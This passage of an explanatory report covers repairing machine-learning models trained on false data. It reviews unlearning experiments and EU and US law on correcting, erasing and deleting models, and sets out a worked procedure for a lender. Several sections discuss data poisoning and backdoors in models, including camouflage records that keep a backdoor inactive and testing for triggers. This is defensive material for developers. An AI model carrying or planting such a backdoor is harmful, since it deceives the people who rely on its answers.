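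In *RESTOR*, Rezaei, Chandu and colleagues (2024) measured this with the language model Llama-3 8B and 1,051 facts about 50 famous people. They trained the model further on 3,000 passages in which many of the facts were false. In one version of the experiment, its accuracy fell from 65.8% to 45.7%. They then applied three unlearning methods to the false passages, without showing the model the correct facts. The table covers the questions that the original model answered correctly and the corrupted model got wrong.

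| Unlearning method | Correct answer returned | New wrong answer | Same wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 21.3% | 66.3% | 12.4% |
| KL divergence | 39.2% | 49.7% | 11.1% |
| Negative preference optimisation (NPO) | 73.4% | 20.2% | 6.4% |

The KL method moves the model's predictions on the false passages as far as possible from its earlier predictions. Like gradient ascent, it mostly replaced one error with another. All three methods would have scored 87% or more on a test that checked only whether the model had stopped giving the false answer.

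NPO also makes the false text less likely, but its updates weaken as the text becomes less probable than it was in the corrupted model. The choice of when to stop training therefore matters less than with gradient ascent, and there is probably less damage to other knowledge. Of the questions the corrupted model still answered correctly, NPO caused the model to get 3.7% wrong, compared with 32.1% for gradient ascent.

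Removing unrelated text from the passages also helped the weaker methods. When Rezaei and colleagues gave the KL method only the false facts, the model's overall accuracy after unlearning rose from 42.0% to 57.7%. But with NPO, the shorter passages lowered accuracy slightly, from 63.4% to 60.5%.

The experiment's design made recovery easier, because the model had learned the true facts before the false ones. A model that has learned only the false version has no earlier knowledge to recover. The team also limited the damage and the repair to the same small set of added weights. Even so, recovery depended on how well the original model had known each kind of fact. The model often recovered citizenships and languages, but usually not causes of death or awards.

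None of the three methods repaired broader damage. Rezaei and colleagues replaced common names in a large collection of encyclopedia passages with the names of five of the famous people, so that each of the five was credited with many other people's biographies. The model's accuracy on those five fell from 67.3% to 30.9%, and the methods left it between 28.4% and 32.4%. The developer then has to supply correct text, much as the lender needs the five corrected loans to reach 10% rather than 11.1%.

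### Why privacy tests do not prove repair

Researchers often evaluate unlearning with membership inference, which uses a model's behaviour to guess whether a record was in its training data. A simple version flags a record as training data if the model's loss on it is below a threshold. Testers can set the threshold so that the test wrongly flags 1% of records that were never in the data. After perfect unlearning, the test should flag only 1% of the deleted records too.

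By this measure, most of the eight methods that Pawelczyk and colleagues tested looked successful. The team then tried a more sensitive test. Before training, they added faint random noise to some records and kept a copy of the noise, ξ. After unlearning, they computed the gradient g, which shows how the model's loss on the original record responds to small changes in the input, and compared it with the noise:

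$$I = \frac{g\cdot\xi}{\varepsilon_p\,\lVert g\rVert}$$

Here ε_p is the typical size of the noise. If the model retains no trace of the noise, I averages zero over many records. None of the methods passed this test completely.

Even a perfect privacy test would not show whether a model is repaired. In the BadNets experiment, a model retrained without 400 of the 500 poisoned images passes any membership test on those 400, because it never processed them, but the backdoor still works. A model can also fail the test after a proper correction. If the lender changes five false defaults to repaid loans and retrains, a good membership test should still detect the five records, since they belong in the data.

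A test of repair has to examine the model's answers. If the developer knows a backdoor's trigger, they can add it to new inputs and count how often the model answers correctly, which is a stricter test than checking that it no longer gives the attacker's answer. If nobody knows the trigger, the developer can keep some of the identified bad records out of the repair and test the model on those. Otherwise, a method could pass by correcting the model's answers only on the records used in the repair, leaving in place the general rule the model learned from them.

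Conversely, when Goel and colleagues swapped only a small number of labels, the models classified new images of the two classes almost normally but still gave wrong answers for the mislabelled training images. They recommend testing the two groups of images separately. The developer also has to measure accuracy on unaffected inputs, where SSD's nine-point loss would show up.

These tests assess the model at the time of the repair, and later changes to its weights can undo the repair. Zhang and colleagues call this shallow unlearning. They had classifiers unlearn one class of specially altered images, then changed the weights slightly to try to recover the model's knowledge of that class. After this, all the approximate methods they compared except fine-tuning gave results far from those of a retrained model. The experiment did not involve a backdoor, but developers often fine-tune a repaired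 model for new tasks, which also changes its weights, so they should repeat the backdoor tests after each such change.

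## What the law requires when training data are wrong

A lender in the European Union must correct a false record of a default when the borrower asks. Whether it must also change a model trained on that record is less clear, partly because accuracy has two meanings. *Guidance for Risk Management of Artificial Intelligence systems* (2025), which the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) issued for the EU institutions it oversees, distinguishes the two meanings. In data protection law, accuracy means that information about a person is true and, where necessary, up to date, while in machine learning it means the share of a model's answers that are right.

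Five false defaults among 100,000 records hardly affect how often the lender's model is right, but each one is a false statement about a borrower. Even when every record is correct, the model still approves the one borrower in ten who will default. The law entitles people to true records but not to a model that is always right. The two meanings of accuracy are still connected. The EDPS warns that an organisation that doesn't measure how often its model is right may produce false information about people, which can also breach the legal duty.

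### The duties to correct, erase and notify

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data is called the controller. Article 5 requires the controller to take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data without delay, even if nobody has complained. Article 16 gives people the right to have inaccurate data about them corrected. Article 18 lets a person who disputes a record demand that the controller stop using it for most purposes while checking its accuracy.

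Under Article 19, a controller that corrects or erases a record must tell everyone to whom it disclosed the data, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. The CNIL, the French data protection authority, recommends in *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects' rights* (2026) that those who share a dataset also require its users, by contract, to pass corrections on. The stale copies of withdrawn datasets described earlier show why a notice to the first recipient may not be enough.

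The right to erasure in Article 17 is narrower than its popular name, the "right to be forgotten", suggests. The EDPB's *2025 Coordinated Enforcement Action* (2026) sets out six grounds for it:

- the controller no longer needs the data for its original purpose;
- the person withdraws consent and the controller has no other legal basis;
- the person successfully objects to the use of the data;
- the controller used the data unlawfully;
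- another law requires erasure;
- an online service collected the data from a child on the basis of consent.

Inaccuracy is not one of the listed grounds for deletion, so a borrower wrongly recorded as having defaulted would normally ask for rectification. Rectification also suits her better, because deletion would remove the evidence that she repaid.

A controller can refuse erasure on five grounds: freedom of expression, legal obligations and public tasks, public health, archiving and research, and legal claims. The law has no general exception for deletions that would make a model less accurate or activate a backdoor. However, the right to erasure covers only data about the person who makes the request. If the 60 loan refusals that kept the lender's backdoor inactive described invented applicants, they were not personal data, and the lender's contract with the contributor would determine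 whether it had to delete them.

Many organisations find it hard to erase personal data even when the data are in files that someone can find and delete, such as back-ups. During 2025, 32 authorities examined how controllers handle erasure, and 764 controllers answered their questionnaire. The EDPB rated overall compliance as "average". Some controllers had difficulty deleting data from back-ups, and some used ineffective anonymisation instead of deletion. The result is not a representative estimate because the authorities chose whom to contact in different ways.

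### Whether the rights reach the model

The argument that a controller must change the model itself runs as follows:

1. The model contains personal data about the person.
2. Those data are false, or one of the grounds for erasure applies.
3. The controller must correct or erase such data wherever it holds them.
4. Therefore, the controller must change the model.

Authorities disagree most about whether large language models contain personal data. In July 2024, the data protection authority of the German state of Hamburg published a discussion paper arguing that they do not. LexBlog reports that the paper treated the model separately from its training and use. According to gdpr.blog.hu's *Development and deployment of AI models in a GDPR compliant way* (2024), this means that people cannot exercise their rights against the model itself, although an AI system's output must still comply with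 the GDPR. On this view, the law covers a false birthplace in a chatbot's answer but not the model's weights.

The EDPB, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, took a different position that December. Its *Opinion 28/2024* (2024) rejected the idea that models trained on personal data are always anonymous. Information from the training data may remain "absorbed" in a model's weights, and it can still relate to a person when encoded as numbers. The legal test is whether anyone could obtain information about identifiable people in the training data by means they are reasonably likely to use. Authorities must apply this test case by case, but some models clearly cannot be anonymous, such as one fine-tuned to imitate a particular person's voice.

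Following the EDPB, the CNIL considers that language models trained on public sources generally contain personal data, especially about public figures. In *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (2026), it expects developers who believe their model is anonymous to document why and, in most cases, to test the claim by trying to extract data from the model.

Germany's Datenschutzkonferenz offers a simpler rule in its June 2025 guidance, under which a model normally contains a piece of information that was in the training data and also appeared in the model's output. The rule applies only to models that are not anonymous, so it doesn't formally contradict Hamburg's paper. It is easy to use but can give the wrong answer. As the CNIL points out, a model may produce a fact by combining patterns from other data, or the surrounding system may have found it through a web search.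 If it came from a search, the person would have to ask whoever runs that part of the system.

Researchers have extracted personal data from some large language models, so Hamburg's general claim that such models contain none is hard to defend. The claim has some technical basis, since a model is too small to store most of its training text, but it can still store some of it. The EDPB's case-by-case test fits the evidence better.

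Under that test, the lender's district model is probably anonymous. It is a single number, the average of 50 labels, and nobody could work out one borrower's label from it without already knowing nearly all the others. The borrowers' rights would then cover only the database and the snapshot, even though five false records have shut the whole district out of credit.

The second premise fails for many of the people affected. An applicant who was new to the district has no false record to correct. She may instead be able to use Article 22, which restricts significant decisions made solely by automated means. Where such decisions are allowed, people generally have the right to contest them and have a human review them. In a 2023 case about the credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be a decision of this kind under Article 22 if a lender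 relies heavily on the score. A review might get her a loan, but it would leave the model unchanged, and her neighbours would still be refused.

### What counts as erasing data from a model

The Datenschutzkonferenz takes the strictest view of what change the law requires if both premises hold. It says that a controller whose model contains data it must erase will normally have to train a new model without them or suitably retrain the existing one, meaning machine unlearning. A controller that chooses unlearning must prove that it worked by showing that nobody can use the model to identify the data as part of its training set.

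This is a membership test. It is a sensible measure of erasure, but a model can pass it and still contain a backdoor, as the previous section explained. The authorities also ask for more where the risk is higher. A high-risk system may need methods still at the research stage, and in some cases even those will not be enough to justify running it.

An output filter takes less work than changing the model's weights because it only checks or blocks certain answers. The German authorities accept filters for rectification, where a controller can intercept a false statement about a person and replace it with the correct one. They also accept them for restriction, the temporary halt to processing under Article 18. The authorities state that a filter does not count as erasure, though it can serve as a stopgap until the controller has changed the model.

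The CNIL is more flexible. It regards retraining as the most effective remedy but accepts filters, "temporarily or definitively", where retraining would be disproportionate. The controller must show that the filter is effective and that users cannot get around it. Where possible, the CNIL prefers filters that apply a general rule to keep personal data out of answers, rather than a list of people who have complained, since a list can help outsiders identify them.

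| Authority | When a controller may use an output filter | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|
| Datenschutzkonferenz | To correct false outputs, to restrict use, or until it has erased the data | Not erasure |
| CNIL | Until the next retraining, or permanently if retraining is disproportionate | Can answer a request, although the data stay in the model |
| EDPS | When unlearning is not viable | A measure to reduce risk, in guidance that sets no compliance rules |
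| Hamburg (language models only) | To control what the system outputs | The model has nothing to erase |

France's CNIL accepts that sufficiently robust safeguards, such as filters, around a model that isn't anonymous can in some cases take the use of the whole system outside the GDPR. A provider that claims this must support it with the results of attempted attacks on the system. The GDPR would still apply to the model without its safeguards.

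The German position is closer to the ordinary meaning of erasure, because anyone who obtains the weights can run them without the filter. The French position is more realistic when a developer cannot afford to retrain its model. Neither kind of filter would help the lender's district, because the refusals there do not mention any of the five borrowers.

### The objection from cost

The main objection to applying these rights to models is that the remedy can be disproportionate to the request. Retraining a large language model because one sentence about one person is wrong would take a great deal of money and energy. The CNIL takes this into account, weighing the sensitivity of the data and the harm to the person against the computing, environmental, human and financial burden on the company.

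Two of its examples show how the balancing might turn out. In one, a public figure asks for erasure from a language model that draws on many public sources and properly describes the person's public role. Because retraining is very expensive, the company may in principle refuse. In the other, a model used to help insurers reveals the financial settlement of a customer's claim in response to certain questions. The company must in principle offer a solution, even though the customer had not objected to the use of the data for training.

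In reply to the objection, a critic of the CNIL could argue from the text of the GDPR that lawmakers chose not to include an exception for cost in the duty to erase. Article 19 excuses a controller from notifying recipients if this would take disproportionate effort, and Article 17 mentions cost where a controller has to tell others about data it made public, but the duty to erase the controller's own data has no such clause. The CNIL could answer that erasure often depends on a successful objection under Article 21, which requires weighing the person's interests against the controller's. That answer is weaker for rectification, which needs no objection.

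Companies can also share the cost of retraining among many requests. If retraining costs €2 million, doing it for one request is unreasonable, but handling 4,000 in the same run costs €500 each. The CNIL allows such batching, within limits. A controller normally has one month to respond and can extend this by two months for complex or numerous requests. Suppose a company retrains every three months and each run takes two weeks. Someone whose request arrives just after the company has frozen its snapshot would wait three and a half months, which is longer than even the extended deadline. The company would have to retrain about every ten weeks, or use a filter in the meantime.

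An authority that weighs requests one at a time can also miss the benefit of retraining. People in the lender's district can borrow only after three corrections. Even if the model did contain personal data, an authority judging only the first request could reasonably conclude that retraining would achieve nothing. The general duty of accuracy in Article 5 is a better basis for such cases, because an authority can enforce it without waiting for three borrowers to complain.

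The CNIL warns that as unlearning improves, controllers may have to grant requests that they can refuse today. But its guidance also says that a controller that cannot identify the people in its training data doesn't have to keep the data just so that it can retrain in response to a request. Deleting the data protects privacy, but the company then loses most of the repair methods that work and may be unable to repair the model later.

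In November 2025, the European Commission proposed adding a proportionality rule to the GDPR for sensitive data, such as health information. A developer who found such data in a training set or a model would have had to remove them unless removal took disproportionate effort. In that case, the developer could lawfully have kept the data but would have had to prevent the model from using them in its outputs, for example with a filter. The proposal was separate from the amendment to the EU's AI Act that took effect in July 2026. The CNIL's January 2026 guidance is based on the GDPR's existing articles.

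### False statements by chatbots

Complaints about chatbots have tested the duty of accuracy most directly. In April 2024, the Austrian privacy organisation noyb complained that ChatGPT gave a wrong date of birth for a public figure. According to noyb, OpenAI said it could not correct the date and could block it only by also blocking other information about the person. In March 2025, noyb filed a second complaint on behalf of a Norwegian man. ChatGPT had falsely said he was convicted of murdering two of his children, alongside correct details about his family and home town.

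The Norwegian case is difficult for the argument about models because there was probably no false record to erase. The model seems to have generated the false criminal accusation itself. If rectification applied only to training data, the man would have no remedy, but the Datenschutzkonferenz also applies it to false outputs. The CNIL gives false accusations of a crime as an example of harm that should weigh heavily in a person's favour.

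An EDPB task force on ChatGPT concluded in May 2024 that general warnings about a chatbot's mistakes help users to interpret its answers but are not enough to comply with the accuracy principle. OpenAI later let ChatGPT search the web for information about people. noyb reported that the chatbot no longer called the Norwegian man a murderer, but objected that the false information might still be in the model. A correct answer from a system with web search is weak evidence about the model's weights, for the same reason that a correct answer from a filtered system is.

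### Data poisoning and the AI Act

Deliberate poisoning also falls under the duty to keep personal data secure. The EDPS lists it as a threat to the integrity of training data and notes that compromised training data can amount to a personal data breach, which by law includes unauthorised alteration. Under the GDPR, a controller must report a breach to its supervisory authority within 72 hours of learning of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. An attacker who changed real borrowers' files would cause such a breach, but one who planted records of people who do not exist might not.

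Under the Datenschutzkonferenz's standard, controllers must effectively prevent data poisoning and rule out training on data that someone has manipulated without authorisation. A hospital that controls its own records can aim for this, but a developer that trains on billions of web pages cannot guarantee it, because 250 documents can be enough to plant a backdoor.

The EU's AI Act covers some errors that data protection law does not, because it also applies to data that are not personal. Article 10 applies to high-risk systems, which include most systems that assess people's creditworthiness. It requires training data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible, free of errors". It also requires developers to look for biases that could lead to discrimination. Article 10 would cover the lender's five false defaults whether or not anyone could recover them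 from the model.

Article 15 requires providers to take appropriate measures to prevent, detect and respond to attempts to manipulate training data or pre-trained components. If a system continues to learn after its release, they must also reduce the risk that its biased outputs become inputs for later training, as happened in the policing example. Under Article 20, a provider that has reason to think its system breaks the rules must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate. This is the closest EU law comes to a duty to repair a model because its training data were wrong, but it does not give the borrower a right to demand the repair.

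These duties do not yet apply. An amendment in force since July 27, 2026 postponed them to December 2, 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as credit scoring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). Until these duties apply, a lender's duties to correct its data come mainly from the GDPR and its industry's rules.

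### Orders to delete models

Authorities can also order a company to delete a model. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has done this in several settlements. In 2021 it required Everalbum, the maker of a photo app, to delete facial recognition models it had developed with users' photos. The FTC alleged that the company had misled users about facial recognition and kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts. In 2022, WW International had to destroy algorithms derived from data its weight-loss app had collected from children without their parents' permission.

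Most of these cases concerned how a company had obtained or used its data, not whether the data were true. The FTC's 2023 case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid came closer to dealing with wrong records. Rite Aid used facial recognition to look for suspected shoplifters, and the FTC alleged that poor-quality images in its database contributed to thousands of false matches. The settlement required the company to delete the images and any models or algorithms built from them. A 2024 order against the software company Avast also required the deletion of algorithms derived from customers' browsing histories.

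The US orders covered models because the companies had derived them from the data, which avoids the dispute over whether a model contains personal data. A similar order could therefore cover even the lender's single number. But the FTC must first establish or settle a case of unlawful conduct, and an individual cannot obtain such an order just by showing that a record is false.

European authorities have a similar power. Under the EDPB's opinion, they may order the erasure of part or all of an unlawfully processed dataset, or of the model itself, according to a summary by the lawyer Odia Kagan, reposted as *What happens if an AI model is developed with unlawfully processed personal data* (Dissent, 2024). The order must be proportionate, which depends partly on whether the model can be retrained. CMS's *EDPB Opinion 28/2024* adds that authorities might order retraining instead.

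If a developer trains a model unlawfully but can show that the finished model is anonymous, meaning it contains no personal data, the original breach should not make later use of the model unlawful, according to A&O Shearman's *EDPB publishes opinion on personal data processing relating to AI model development*. The developer can still face a fine for the training. A company that had unlawfully collected the loan records could therefore lose the records and pay a fine, but possibly keep using the 20% estimate it had calculated from them.

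## An ordered procedure for correcting records and models

The law requires the lender to correct false records but mostly lets the lender choose the order of the steps. The order matters because some steps destroy what later steps need.

Suppose a data supplier sends the lender the repayment histories of 6,000 past loans. A faulty software update at the supplier has marked 200 of these loans, all in three districts, as defaults, although the borrowers repaid them early. The lender trains its district model on data that include this file and uses the model for six months, until one of the 200 borrowers complains.

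| District | Records | Recorded defaults | Of these, false | Learned risk | Risk after deleting the false defaults | Risk after correcting them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 1,000 | 220 | 120 | 22.0% | 11.4% | 10.0% |
| East | 800 | 140 | 60 | 17.5% | 10.8% | 10.0% |
| South | 400 | 78 | 20 | 19.5% | 15.3% | 14.5% |

The lender's cut-off is 15%, so it has refused everyone in these districts. Correcting the records would make all three eligible for credit again, but deleting them would still leave South just above the cut-off.

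If a clerk responds to the complaint by deleting the borrower's record, the lender also loses the file number that could lead it to the other 199. If the developers retrain the model that afternoon, the new model learns the same 199 errors, and the lender may close the case. If the lender corrects its own database but the supplier doesn't fix its software, the next monthly file may overwrite the corrections. If the lender deletes the old model too early, it can no longer reproduce the refusals it needs to review. If the poisoning was deliberate, hasty retraining can do even more harm by activating a backdoor that camouflage records had kept inactive.

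| Step | Who acts | What they record |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Receive and verify the report | Complaints staff and data team | Date, record concerned, evidence of the error |
| 2. Preserve a restricted copy | Data team, with legal advice | Old value, who may see it, when to delete it |
| 3. Correct the source | Supplier and database manager | New value, reason, who approved it |
| 4. Locate copies and models | Data team | Every snapshot, model and score that used the records |
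| 5. Judge the harm | Risk staff | Groups and decisions affected |
| 6. Suspend the model or filter its output | Manager responsible for the model | Start, scope, condition for ending the measure |
| 7. Wait, retrain in part or retrain fully | Developers | Choice, reasons, snapshot used |
| 8. Test by group and for triggers | Staff who did not carry out the repair | Version of the test data, results |
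| 9. Replace and retire the old model | Operations staff | Version running at each site |
| 10. Tell recipients | Legal staff | Whom they told, when, and the replies |
| 11. Review past decisions | Lending staff | Decisions recalculated, people contacted |

A serious error can justify step 6 on the day the report arrives, before anyone has traced its cause.

Most of the steps come from official guidance, which recommends them without measuring how much each one helps. Experiments support a few of them, showing that retraining reliably repairs a model when the list of bad records is complete, and that testing each group separately reveals damage that doesn't show in overall accuracy. The rest of the procedure is based mainly on reasoning about what could go wrong.

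### What has to be in place beforehand

The Datenschutzkonferenz tells developers to set up an internal process at the design stage for handling people's requests. Where the law requires developers to inform people about the data they have collected, they must also wait a reasonable period before training so that people can exercise their rights. The guidance doesn't specify the length of this period.

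If the lender had told all 6,000 borrowers what the supplier's file said about them and waited 30 days, it might have avoided the repair. If only one in twenty of the 200 affected borrowers had checked and complained, ten people would have reported the same fault in the file before it reached the model. The waiting period works less well for errors that people can't recognise in their own records, and it doesn't catch planted records of people who don't exist.

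Dataset documentation helps the lender with the next step, finding where an error came from. The German authorities recommend that developers keep a standard description of each dataset, covering its contents, source, version, date and original purpose, and update it after every change. The EDPS adds that the metadata should list processing steps such as cleaning. Without that list, the lender couldn't easily tell whether the supplier had miscoded the loans or the lender's own import program had misread them.

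The Datenschutzkonferenz also recommends making raw data searchable and storing checksums of the whole dataset or of individual records. A checksum of the whole dataset shows only that something has changed, while checksums of individual records show which ones changed. Neither kind of checksum would have caught the 200 false defaults, which were already wrong when the file arrived.

### Verifying the report and keeping the evidence

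The complaints staff compare the borrower's record with her bank statements and find that she repaid the loan. They should also check whether the mistake could affect other people, because a wrong code is more likely to recur than a single mistyped figure.

At this point nobody knows whether the error was deliberate. NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), written with other US agencies and partners in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, suggests as a rule of thumb that a slow change in a system's behaviour is more likely to come from data drift, in which real-world data comes to differ from the training data, and an abrupt change is more likely to come from an attack.

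The rule is a weak guide here. The supplier's software update unintentionally changed the three districts' estimates all at once. The agencies give a switch from miles to kilometres as an example of drift, and that would also be abrupt. A backdoor, however, might not change the monitored figures at all. The lender should therefore treat the cause as unknown until it has traced the records to their source.

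Before anyone changes the record, the data team saves the old version where only investigators can open it. Under the German guidance, restricting data means marking it to limit its future use. The training program must therefore skip marked records, or the old versions will end up in the next snapshot. The 200 borrowers want correction rather than erasure, which makes it easier to justify keeping the old values for a limited time. If a borrower had a right to erasure, the lender would need a legal ground, such as a pending legal claim, to keep her old values.

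Keeping a complete history of changes can conflict with erasing data. The NSA recommends a signed, append-only ledger, where people can add entries but can't remove any without detection. It concedes that an organisation may need to delete older material. One way to avoid this conflict is to store only record numbers and checksums in the ledger and keep the personal data elsewhere.

Even a checksum can reveal the contents of a short record. If a record contains one of 2,000 districts, one of 50 loan sizes and one of two outcomes, there are only 200,000 possible records, and a computer can calculate the checksums of all of them in less than a second. The lender can prevent this by adding a long random secret to each record before calculating its checksum, then destroying the secret when it erases the record.

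### Correcting the source and finding every copy

The lender sends the supplier the complaint and the file number. The supplier finds the fault, identifies the other 199 loans and issues a corrected file. Until that file arrives, the lender should have its import program use the lender's own verified corrections instead of the supplier's values.

The NSA recommends storing each lasting change as a new entry, signed by the person who made it. When a training run begins, the program should check that the database is still authentic. If the check fails, the NSA advises stopping the run and auditing the entire database.

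The data team then follows the lineage forwards, from the 200 records to the snapshots that include them, to the models trained on those snapshots, and to the scores from those models in customers' files. This often fails because preparing the data breaks the lineage. *OriginBlame* (2026) describes how developers combine thousands of sources, divide the text into tokens and pack them together, after which nobody can tell which line came from whom. The developer can then either guess or discard far too much. If the lender knew only that the supplier's file contained errors, it might delete all 6,000 records, losing 29 correct ones for each false one.

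*OriginBlame* presents a tool that keeps the link to the original contributor through each of these stages, down to individual tokens, so a developer can look up every training line from one person. The results are exact if the original link was correct. According to *Tracing the Roots* (2026), recorded ancestry can also connect a dataset to its origin after it has been rewritten too heavily for a search for similar text to find a match.

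Version names can mislead the team too. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) points out that people often call a compressed copy of a model by the original's name, although it is a separate file. The lender might replace the model at head office while its branches keep using a compressed copy. The paper also includes policy decisions in the lineage, because a different threshold can change which model an organisation releases even when the training stays the same. The lender's 15% cut-off belongs in the record, since nobody can explain an old refusal without knowing the cut-off at the time.

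As Shrishak notes, lineage is necessary but not sufficient, because it doesn't show how a record influenced a model. The lender's list of affected models therefore shows which models to test, some of which may be only slightly wrong.

### Judging and limiting the harm

The number of bad records is a poor measure of harm. The 200 false defaults are 0.2% of the lender's 100,000 records, but suppose that they led to 900 refusals in six months. Most of the refused applicants have never had a false record.

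It is better to estimate what each correction would change, which the lender can do for the district model without retraining. North's estimate would fall to the cut-off after 70 corrections, East's after 20 and South's after 18. The EDPS describes risk in terms of likelihood and severity and leaves each organisation to set its own criteria. Here the error has already affected decisions, so the lender still has to assess how badly it affects people and how easily the lender can undo it. Someone whose loan is late may lose the house they were buying, and the lender can't reverse that.

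The lender can block automatic refusals in North, East and South and send those applications to its staff. Suspending the model everywhere would also stop the false refusals, but might delay loans in districts where the model works. The German guidance describes a similar safeguard, in which a system holds a case as "pending" until a person has reviewed it. The guidance also suggests a fixed minimum time before anyone can confirm the result. The lender should also hide the model's estimate from the reviewers, since someone who sees "22% risk" beside an application may simply agree with it.

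A block like this is only a stopgap. Staff may forget why it exists, or a software update may remove it. The block needs an owner and a condition for removing it, such as a new model passing its tests.

### Waiting, partial retraining or full retraining

The lender's model is a set of averages, so full retraining takes a few seconds and there is no reason to wait. With a large neural network, the choice depends on cost and on how complete the list of bad records is. SISA would save time only if the supplier's records were concentrated in a few shards. The Datenschutzkonferenz advises developers to prefer a model they can retrain quickly, if it performs well enough.

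The repair should use the old snapshot with only the 200 corrections applied. If the developers also add six months of new data, they can't tell which change caused a difference in the results. New data can also contain new poison. NIST describes attackers who sent millions of emails to corrupt Gmail's spam filter, and others who submitted altered ransomware samples to VirusTotal, a service that identifies malicious software. Both attacks relied on the system learning from what the attackers sent. The lender can update its data in a separate run after testing the repair.

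Waiting is sometimes reasonable. Shrishak describes a policy of retiring models periodically instead of retraining after every deletion request. The organisation deletes the requested data from its files immediately. It keeps the model until enough requests have accumulated, then deletes the model and trains a new one. The policy relies on differential privacy. If ε measures the limit that this sets on the effect of one record, then for k records and any set S of possible models,

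$$\Pr[\text{model}\in S \text{ with the records}] \le e^{k\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\text{model}\in S \text{ without them}]$$

With ε at 0.1, ten records can make an outcome up to about 2.7 times as likely. For 200 records, the limit is about 485 million times, which is too high to be a useful guarantee. The policy therefore suits scattered individual requests, but the lender would have to retrain at once if a supplier's error affected many records in the same way.

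Shrishak doesn't say how many requests are enough to retire a model, and acknowledges that nobody knows exactly how the accumulated records affect it, so when to retire it remains a matter of judgement. Differential privacy's mathematical guarantee is sound, but NIST warns that the technique can make a model less accurate.

### Batching and the right to prompt correction

Batching spreads the cost of retraining over many requests, but people wait while the batch fills. A simple model makes the conflict visible. Suppose retraining costs C, r requests arrive each day, and each day of waiting costs the person concerned h. If the company retrains every T days, the average request waits T/2 days, so the total cost per day is

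$$\frac{C}{T} + \frac{r\,h\,T}{2}$$

This is lowest when

$$T = \sqrt{\frac{2C}{r\,h}}$$

If retraining costs €2 million, 40 requests arrive each day and each day's delay costs a person €10, the best interval between retrainings is 100 days. If the delay instead costs each person €160 a day because they can't borrow in the meantime, the best interval falls to 25 days.

The formula shows that a company should retrain more often when errors do more harm. It can't be used to determine what the company owes a particular person, because severe harm to one borrower, such as losing her house, may not be visible in an average. Legal deadlines also apply to her request whatever the average is. Companies have an incentive to underestimate h because their customers bear that harm.

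The company can avoid much of the conflict by providing some remedies before it retrains the model. The lender can correct the complainant's record on the day it verifies her complaint and have an employee decide her next application without the model, so that only the retraining has to wait for the batch.

That protects people who complain, but not applicants who don't know that someone else's false record affects them, so the rule for ending a batch should take them into account. Retraining on a fixed date, or earlier if the corrections already received would change decisions for any group, is a better rule than retraining after every 100 corrections nationwide. South needs only 19 corrections to get below the cut-off, but under the 100-correction rule its residents would have to wait for 81 more in other places. The lender can use its averages to check every night whether any group's decisions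 would change. For a neural network the check is only an estimate, which is a reason to keep the fixed intervals short.

### Testing the new model

Shrishak considers it essential to check a model's accuracy for subgroups after unlearning. The EDPS lists three measures to compare across groups. For the lender, the false positive rate is the share of repaying borrowers whom the model would have refused, and the false negative rate is the share of defaulters whom it would have accepted. Calibration compares the predicted risk of default with the share of borrowers who defaulted.

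The old model refuses everyone in North, East and South, so its false positive rate there is 100%. The repaired model accepts everyone in those districts, so the false positive rate falls to zero and the false negative rate rises to 100%, as in every other district the lender accepts. These two rates only show whether a district is above or below the cut-off. Calibration is more informative for this model, since it would show that North's predicted risk was 22% when 10% of its borrowers defaulted.

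The lender must correct its test data first. If it set aside some of the supplier's records for testing, those records contain the same false defaults. In North, 22% of the test loans would be marked as defaults. This matches the old model's estimate and makes the repaired model's estimate look 12 percentage points too low, so a team that relied on the test would reject the correct model.

Small groups also make the results uncertain. South's corrected estimate of 14.5% is based on 400 records, so its typical sampling error is about 1.8 percentage points. The corrected records put South below the 15% cut-off, but if later data push the estimate slightly above it, the lender should still have a person review refusals there.

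Testing for triggers is harder. The lender can take ordinary applications, add each unusual code from the supplier's records and see whether the decision changes. This finds only the triggers the lender thinks to try. NIST reports that researchers designed most backdoor defences for image classifiers and for triggers with a fixed pattern. It also cites work showing that a backdoor is indistinguishable from a natural feature of the data unless one makes assumptions about the attack. A clean result is therefore some evidence against a backdoor but doesn't rule one out.

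The German authorities require developers to repeat their tests after changes and updates and to document the results. The NSA also considers it necessary to validate a model again whenever it takes in new data or user feedback. Both rules are sensible because training on clean data after a repair can strengthen a backdoor that an earlier test missed.

### Replacing the model and telling recipients

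Once the new model passes, operations staff install it at every site and compare the checksums of the installed files with those of the approved version to find the branches still using a compressed copy of the old model. They also remove the old model's scores from customers' files so that the next snapshot doesn't include them.

When developers retrain a model to remove unnecessary data or a discriminatory effect, the Datenschutzkonferenz says they must delete the obsolete model unless logging or transparency duties prevent it. The lender should therefore take the old model out of service immediately, but it may have grounds to keep one locked copy until it has reviewed past decisions. It should set a deletion date for that copy, because a copy with no owner can easily end up back in use.

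The notice to recipients should identify the 200 records, give the old and new values, and name the affected model versions, because another lender could not find the affected records from a statement like "We have improved our data." If the lender sold its scores to a broker, the broker also needs the dates between which the scores were wrong. A recipient's reply confirming that it has applied the correction is worth recording, but it is weaker evidence than a corrected score that the lender can check.

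### Reviewing past decisions

Repairing the model helps future applicants. The 900 people whom the lender has already refused get nothing unless someone reopens their cases.

The lender recalculates each decision with the old model to confirm that its records are complete, then recalculates it with the repaired model. It keeps the applicant's details and the cut-off as they were at the time, so that only the correction can change the result. In this case all 900 refusals become approvals. If 500 of them were in North, 300 in East and 100 in South, and these applicants resemble the districts' borrowers, about 805 would have repaid. The lender can't tell which ones, so it should offer all 900 applicants a new decision based on their current circumstances.

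Such a review depends on evidence that the lender collected long before the complaint. The German guidance requires tamper-proof documentation of the important settings and steps behind a system's outputs, where these are known, and a record of which system processed which data. If a system supports significant decisions, the content that matters for the decision must be reproducible. If a language model gave a different assessment each time, no one could tell whether an old decision had changed because of the correction or by chance.

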